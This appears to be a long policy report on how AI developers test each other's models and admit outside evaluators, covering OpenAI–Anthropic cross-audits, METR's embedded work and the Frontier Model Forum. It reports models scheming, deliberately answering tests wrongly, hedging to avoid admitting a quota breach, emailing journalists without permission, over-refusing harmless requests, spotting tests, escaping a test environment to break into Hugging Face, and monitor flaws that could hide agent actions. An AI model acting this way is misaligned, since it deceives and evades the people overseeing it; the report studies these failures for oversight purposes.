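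o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini was similarly weak. OpenAI warned that one scenario could dominate an average. A model that schemed in 91 of 100 runs of one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 7%, the same as a model that schemed 7% of the time in all of them. The first has a specific fault that a developer might be able to fix, while the second is slightly unreliable everywhere. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero or low.

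### What a rival saw differently

Each company found that the other's models refused too much. Anthropic found that o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, while OpenAI found that Claude was the most likely to refuse factual questions. A customer who read only one of the reports would have been misled about which company's models were overcautious.

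OpenAI also noticed a difference in how the models reasoned before deceiving someone. When o3 planned to answer test questions wrongly, it wrote that it would get particular ones "purposely wrong". Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with lying. After exceeding a computing quota, for example, it planned an explanation that stressed technical details and avoided a direct admission. This could matter for Anthropic because developers monitor written reasoning for signs of deception, and a monitor that looks for open statements of intent would catch o3 more easily than Opus 4.

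In its main audit, Anthropic tested the Claude models without extended reasoning. OpenAI usually left extended reasoning on, and found that it sometimes made the models behave worse.

Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the results mostly confirmed its existing priorities, such as reducing sycophancy and misuse. Some of the tests covered less familiar behaviour. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives tried to restore the hotels' supply, GPT-4.1 emailed journalists without permission. All the models, including Anthropic's own, occasionally did something similar.

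Neither company reported finding a serious danger that it didn't already know about. The exercise is therefore only modest evidence that each rival finds faults that the other has missed, and better evidence that they disagree about which faults matter.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Both companies warned against precise comparisons between their models. Several features of the tests favoured one side or the other, sometimes in unexpected ways.

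| Feature | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's software for tool use was built for Claude | OpenAI's models looked less capable |
| Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults | Claude looked worse |
| OpenAI developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models | OpenAI's models looked worse |
| OpenAI's grader mistook polite redirection for compliance | Claude looked worse |

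Because of the first of these, GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of Anthropic's transcripts, often writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. A model that cannot use its tools properly may appear safe simply because it fails to carry out the harmful action.

These biases don't cancel out, because they affect different tests by unknown amounts. A finding is more persuasive when it goes against the expected bias. For example, Claude followed the instruction hierarchy better than OpenAI's models did, but this is weak evidence that Claude is better, because OpenAI's staff had found the hardest prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's praise for o3 is stronger evidence, because the auditor, judge and software were all Anthropic's own.

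Even that finding depends on the method. Anthropic also used a second auditor, which received no list of scenarios and made many short attempts to provoke bad behaviour. After 50 investigations of each model, o3 looked no better than the Claude 4 models. Given that result and Sonnet 4's success as a maths tutor with its reasoning off, VentureBeat's summary for business readers is too simple to use as a general rule. VentureBeat said that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks while general chat models were susceptible to misuse.

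Some models also suspected that they were taking a test. Opus 4 wrote that the promise about the restricted tool might be "a test of decision-making under pressure", and o3 called an impossible coding task a likely honeypot, or trap. Such suspicion can lower a model's measured rate of scheming without making it any safer in real use. Suppose a model schemes in 20% of runs when it believes the scenario and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in half of all runs, its measured rate is 10%. If it learns to recognise tests and becomes suspicious in 80% of runs, the rate falls to 4%.

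Finally, the testers had no access to training data, earlier versions of the models or unreleased models. They could see that GPT-4.1 helped with misuse, but unlike researchers studying OLMo, they could not look for the stage of training that caused it. They also could not delay a launch. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured because the tested models had been in use for a while without major surprises. An outside test would be most useful for a new model, which has no such record.

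### What a competitor gains

A company could win customers from a rival by publishing a harsh report on the rival's models. The tester chooses the scenarios, so it could pick ones on which its own models do well and still report only true results. A lenient report might instead encourage the rival to be lenient in return, and both companies benefit if the public and governments think the industry is checking itself. Ehsan (2026) warns in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, that two dominant laboratories could end up certifying each other and raising barriers to smaller competitors without making anyone much safer.

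Because they published on the same day, neither company could wait to read the other's public report and then write a harsher one. They shared results beforehand, which helped correct mistakes but also let each company see how the other had judged it while it could still soften its own report. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company did so.

The reports are somewhat reassuring because each company made an admission that didn't help it. Anthropic said that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI blamed its own grader for much of Claude's apparent weakness on jailbreaks. However, both companies also said that newer models had improved on the faults, which softened the criticism and promoted those models.

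Reuters reported in October 2026 that both companies had sought significant control over what independent evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Tests through a public API reveal much less about how a model was made, which probably made it easier for the two rivals to let each other publish.

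But even API access can help a competitor, since a thousand long conversations can serve as a safety test, as research on a competing product or as material for distillation. The same summer, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service, according to the trade site SQ Magazine. The two companies still published their reports. The dispute shows that a rival can test a model only with its developer's permission. The developer could withdraw that permission for a legitimate commercial reason, or use such a reason to get rid of a critic.

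Legal liability may also deter the company being tested from taking part. Ehsan points out that if a rival warns a developer about a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the warning becomes written evidence that the developer knew about the danger. A company that refuses to take part avoids creating that record. This is an argument for requiring every developer to take part, though a tester might write more cautiously if it knew its findings could end up in court.

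### Attempts at a second round

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarises the proposed terms, which the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier in the year. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Neither company would have kept the other's data.

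Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the negotiations as still under way in September. Ehsan wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but he was relying on a podcast's summary of the reporting. Leading developers do not appear to have published any evaluations of each other's models since the pilot.

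The ban on keeping data would have made distillation harder, but if it covered transcripts, it would also have made the results harder to check. OpenAI found its grader's errors by reviewing the answers, and a tester that had deleted the answers could not respond to a complaint of unfair scoring. The companies could have let a neutral third party keep the transcripts.

On 14 September, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies run their safety tests on one another's models, according to EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. The tests would take place before release, which would remedy one of the pilot's main limitations. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he conceded the method might be imperfect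 and said his rivals had not accepted it. The next day, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that it was working on safety with its two main competitors. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) says this work had already been going on for several weeks, so it was not a response to Musk.

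Musk's scheme would require 72 separate evaluations for every round of new models if nine companies each tested the other eight, and each company would have to learn the quirks of eight unfamiliar systems. Bowman and colleagues found that even one partnership took substantial effort, and they expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing.

They preferred to publish the tests so that any developer or outside researcher could run them. Anthropic has released SHADE-Arena and the blackmail scenarios, among others. This spreads a company's ideas with much less effort, and a developer can run a rival's published test on an unreleased model without showing the model to anyone. But the developer is then reporting its own results again, and it could train a model to pass a test whose questions are public. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal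 safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. By then, OpenAI had agreed to give four independent organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

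## METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators shared by rival developers

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each had only the access that any customer could buy. A developer that would never show a rival its unreleased models may still show them to an assessor with no competing product. If several rivals give the same assessor access, it can ask them all the same questions and publish the answers without revealing one company's secrets to another. A shared assessor would also need only nine evaluations to cover nine companies, which would need 72 to test one another, as Musk proposed.

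METR is the best example so far of an evaluator shared by rival developers. In 2026 it worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI on a joint report, and then had staff working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The same questions for four companies

In May 2026 METR published a report on what AI models could do inside those four companies, all of which cooperated. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it was the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with before anyone outside the company knows they exist. METR considered whether the models had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without the company's permission and pursue goals of their own, such as getting more computing power. It concluded that models at all four could start one on a "minimal" scale.

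That conclusion depends on what a company lets its agents do, what records it keeps of their actions, and who checks the records, so nobody could have reached it by sending prompts to a public model. METR placed its researcher David Rein inside Anthropic to look for ways around the company's defences, and he found several weaknesses that models could exploit.

A conclusion about all four companies is probably easier to publish than one about a single company, because it singles nobody out for bad publicity and reveals little about any one company's defences. But a regulator who reads only the joint conclusion can't tell which company most needs to improve.

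### From the Hugging Face intrusion to the September pledges

Two months later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. The agents had left so much material that the investigators handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, although they considered these much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

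Six days may be enough time to reconstruct one incident but not to find out whether there were others. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation is untested, but if it is even partly right, an inquiry into one incident would have missed most of the problem.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As a first step, he proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

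On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that wording by hiring one firm to review one system. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators, how much access to give them or whom they should report to.

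Anthropic and OpenAI then had to negotiate the details. On 5 October they were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had become easier. Both companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

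The ban on working at two laboratories would remove much of the benefit of a shared assessor. Someone who has seen how Anthropic monitors its agents is more likely to notice if OpenAI lacks a particular check. If METR had to separate its two teams, it could still train them in the same methods and compare their published results, but neither team could use what the other had learned in confidence. The companies' worry is also reasonable, because an evaluator who learns a useful training technique at one company will still know it when visiting a competitor. METR could reduce this risk by letting the teams share test methods and known types of failure, but not details of how either company trains its models.

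### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public.

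OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what goes on inside the models, to help OpenAI monitor and correct their training.

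| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Selected models, training records, test results and other material for each task; no access to Slack, the internal messaging service |
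| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Publication | METR doesn't need approval | Assessors publish after OpenAI removes confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR can object publicly | Can include the evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
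| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment; no terms reported for the others |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

Accounts differ on what Anthropic withholds. Reuters reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, says Anthropic can remove these from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture, because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and evaluators who know the design can take that into account even if they cannot publish it.

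Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Those inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. If Anthropic decided to release a model that METR considered dangerous, METR could object but could not stop the release.

OpenAI's arrangement has strengths that the table doesn't show. Four organisations with different methods are less likely to miss a problem than one is. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying and test versions of the model from different points in the run. It can also read records of what the model did in training and what OpenAI's monitors flagged, so it can look for failures that the monitors missed.

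Apollo's work comes closest to testing a safety case. The plan, which thezvi quotes in full, is to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If a model can plan sabotage without revealing it in its written reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence that it has made none. Apollo will therefore have to assess how well the monitoring works before it can rely much on those records.

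### Employee-like access

Most criticism of OpenAI's programme is that its terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's Slack messages (see Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). thezvi adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In September, by contrast, Anthropic listed checking such commitments among the purposes of embedded evaluation.

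OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that METR's task is narrower than METR wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour in a company's models and asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Instead, METR is starting with one training run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

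Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to and often approves the members of the assessors' teams. Letting the company choose whom assessors speak to is a serious limit, because the most useful informant may be someone it would not think of or would prefer not to offer.

Suppose an engineer knows that a colleague switched off a monitor for a weekend, although the official records show it running. At Anthropic, the engineer could mention this to a METR researcher over lunch. At OpenAI, if an engineer who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before continuing the conversation. This requirement may deter someone with bad news about the company from approaching Apollo at all.

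Apollo can publish an approved employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong or may know only part of a story. But in the example, a reader would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, not that a monitor had been off.

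OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no accepted standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Standards are indeed lacking, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says so too. But Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier without such standards, and Altman himself used the phrase "employee-like access".

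OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord requires so little. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He still welcomes the four assessments, as does Nathan Calvin, provided they lead to broader ones. The planned second round with Transluce is modest evidence that they will, since it would cover more models and examine how test results influence release decisions.

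### The three dismissals

In October, before it had signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion.

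Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. He also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders and feared the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

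Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the three employees shared and what the policy allowed. Both accounts may be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator useful information. Either way, OpenAI's staff have good reason to be careful until they know what they can tell an evaluator. Anthropic has told its staff to treat METR's team as they would colleagues working on the same risks. That leaves less room for such misunderstandings, though an employee might still worry about saying something that damages the company.

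### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for evaluating companies' models, though Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given it access to models and free use of them. The page also lists the assessments METR has done with each company. METR still needs the companies' permission to do this work, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them if it wants to evaluate their models again.

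So far METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing, and because METR had earlier found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic gave METR broader access five months later, which suggests that harsh reviews do not necessarily end the relationship.

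Accenture's position is more awkward because the consulting company was already Anthropic's business partner when Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as an evaluator in September. Anthropic (2025) describes both a joint business group built around Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model. Each company also expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up evaluation work. If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, the report could hurt sales in another part of Accenture.

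Accenture has similar partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it isn't obviously biased towards Anthropic over its main rival. But it earns money by installing both companies' models, which gives it a reason to go easy on both. These ties fit badly with Anthropic's own conditions for independence, even if Accenture is too large to depend on one supplier.

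The arrangement has two advantages. Accenture sees how large organisations use AI, which a small research group might not, and few non-profits could spend $1 billion on training evaluators. For now, though, Anthropic gives Faculty less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with. A favourable report written by a business partner and approved by Anthropic would be weak evidence of safety.

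Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI, the company it is assessing. OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, so thezvi considers the work closer to a contract than an independent assessment. The work could make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much about them.

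### Whether a small team can find much

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's collection of comments, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident inspectors, and that six people with an employee's access have to read as many documents as an employee does while also designing their own tests. He expects them to leave some things unreviewed.

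A small team of evaluators that can read only some of a company's records can find common problems fairly reliably, but it will probably miss a rare one, such as a single attempt by a model to copy itself out of the company. Suppose the team reads a randomly chosen tenth of the records. If 20 records show the same kind of misbehaviour, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, but it falls to 10% if only one record shows it.

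In practice, evaluators look first where they expect trouble, and employees can point them to it, so open conversation with staff partly makes up for a small team. AI agents can read what the evaluators don't get to, although the Hugging Face investigators' experience is a warning against relying on them too heavily.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try out embedded evaluation. The researchers found several new flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

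During that trial, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who had to use company devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, so readers could not tell whether the missing parts would have changed their view. The November terms are better in this respect, at least for Apollo, which can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

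The trial is the clearest published result of embedded evaluation so far. In November, METR also reported on how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. But that work began under an earlier arrangement, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). As of early December, neither METR's new team at Anthropic nor OpenAI's four assessors appear to have published any findings.

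### How much assurance they can give

Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance that are a useful standard for judging both arrangements. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

OpenAI's arrangement belongs at the lowest level. Each assessor has a defined task, and those with a published timetable will finish within months. OpenAI decides which models, records and employees they have access to. The assessors could still discover something important, such as a kind of misbehaviour that a large training run produced and OpenAI's monitors overlooked. But their work won't show that the company as a whole handles risk well, because nobody is examining that.

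METR's position at Anthropic more plausibly reaches the second level. The team can examine the company's practices as well as its models, pursue a question across departments, and publish unfavorable findings without the company's permission. But nearly everything known about the arrangement comes from Anthropic. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report. Until that report appears, outsiders can't judge whether the access works as Anthropic describes. If Anthropic redacts as much from the embedded team's reports as it did from METR's November report, readers will again have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

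Neither arrangement comes close to the top two levels. METR's team at Anthropic works on the company's laptops and reads the company's records. If a developer deleted a log before the evaluators arrived, or trained a model on computers that did not appear in its internal systems, the evaluators might find nothing wrong in the records they could see. They would probably learn of it only if an employee told them, and employees who helped hide it would be the least likely to tell.

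## The Frontier Model Forum and nuclear operators' mutual inspections

Staff from a rival AI company might notice a missing log or a disabled monitor sooner than most outsiders would, because they run similar systems. American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s. AI developers have so far set up a much looser arrangement.

### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a non-profit to identify good safety practices and help members share information. Amazon and Meta joined later. All six companies had a seat on the board by 2025, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The Forum doesn't give a staff number in the report, but at $200,000 a person, $3 million would pay for only 15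 people and nothing else.

The Forum publishes briefs on subjects such as biological risk thresholds and manages a $12 million research fund that members and philanthropists paid for. One grant went to SecureBio for a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Anthropic discovers a prompt that gets Claude to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can send the prompt to the other five companies, whose staff can try it on their own models the same day. Otherwise they might learn of the prompt only after somebody had used it.

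Members have since exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They have also used the arrangement to write guidance on prompts that could be used for either research or an attack. The Forum didn't say how many exchanges took place or give an example of a fault that a member had fixed as a result, so outsiders can't judge how useful the exchanges are.

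Sharing is voluntary, so a member can withhold an embarrassing failure. The agreement also doesn't require companies to disclose how they train models, supervise their own agents or decide on a launch. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum distinguished this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification. Only members receive the information, though in February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

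To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must have the expertise and resources to build or widely deploy frontier models, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. It doesn't have to meet any particular safety standard or let anyone check its record. Meta has a seat on the board even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

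### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined. The main account of its early years is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

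INPO sends a team, including staff on loan from other operators, to each plant roughly every two years. The team spends about two weeks watching people run the control room, carry out repairs and respond to drills. A shift supervisor from another plant can tell when a crew has got used to ignoring an alarm. The visitors also take ideas back to their own plants.

INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO showed the industry's chief executives how all the plants had scored. An executive whose plant did badly had to face the others, who knew that an accident at his plant could cause problems for them too.

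The operators also own a mutual insurance company that requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. Since the operators would all help pay for an accident, they have a financial reason to want honest inspections of each other.

INPO does not publish its inspection reports, although the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read them. The secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes, but it leaves the public dependent on INPO and the regulator. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold the reports on safety events that INPO had given it voluntarily.

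Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner had not solved the problems. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management, and its top executives left. Rees calls the regulator the "gorilla in the closet", because INPO's advice carried more weight when executives knew the regulator might step in.

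American plants became much more reliable in the years after Three Mile Island, and emergency shutdowns became rarer. INPO probably contributed, but the government also tightened its rules in the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### Which conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every American operator | Six companies on the Forum's board in 2025, without xAI or any Chinese developer |
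| Competition | Mostly local monopolies when INPO began | Direct rivals for the same customers |
| Common standard | INPO's criteria, on top of federal rules | None that all accept |
| Cost of a bad grade | Higher insurance premiums and embarrassment among peers | No grades |
| Private exchange of findings | Yes | Yes, within the Forum |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Yes | No equivalent |

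Competition is probably the hardest of these differences to overcome. In the 1980s, a power company in Ohio lost nothing if one in Georgia copied its training programme. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn commercially valuable information, and both companies already worry that METR's staff might carry secrets between them. The companies could limit peer inspections to topics like how each investigates incidents or guards its weights, but inspectors would then see less of the training process, where misbehaviour may begin.

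AI developers also depend less clearly on each other's safety than nuclear operators do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident led to demands for controls on the whole industry, so one developer's accident can harm the others. But a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic, whereas most households couldn't choose another electricity supplier in 1979.

The government also has much less power over AI developers than over nuclear operators. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework, a small sum for the companies at the frontier. The federal government can stop a model in some circumstances. Its June 2026 export order forced Anthropic to switch off two models, but the order concerned foreign access rather than poor safety practice. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes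 a bill Anthropic has since drafted that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The nuclear regulator was able to close Peach Bottom because operators were sleeping on duty, without having to show a risk of that kind.

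Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set rules for reporting incidents, certify independent auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners had not agreed whether it should test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers at first.

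Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body in July and compared it to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, so it can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. A body that three companies set up by themselves could at most expel a member, which could still sell its models. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry. The new body does not appear to have launched by early December.

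### What developers could copy from each other

Even without inspections, developers could learn a good deal from each other's published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scores 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

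They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, suppose one company scores 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 60%. Their averages are 40% and 30%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each criterion would average 70%. For the 12 policies, the combined score was 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score.

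Companies have the most to copy from each other in governance, where the combined score was 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Banks have had such posts for decades, and an AI company can create them without revealing how it trains its models.

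Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. A visiting inspector would have little good practice to pass on in these areas. The combined score of 54% also depends partly on the method. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding benchmark, judged what companies had written rather than what they did, and acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

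The policies are public, so companies could have copied the better ones. Most of those that didn't probably lacked a strong enough reason. INPO gave nuclear plant owners such a reason by grading their plants in front of the owners' peers. Dario Amodei describes a weaker incentive in his second essay on pacing, which thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. This works for practices that job candidates can see and care about, which may not include internal audit.

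Inspectors could also check whether the written policy affects decisions, for instance by asking whether the risk executive has ever delayed a launch. But a peer body can spread bad habits as well as good ones. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so if one relaxes its safeguards, the others may feel free to follow. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had to meet minimum standards set by federal rules.

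### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't argue that the agreement was justified.

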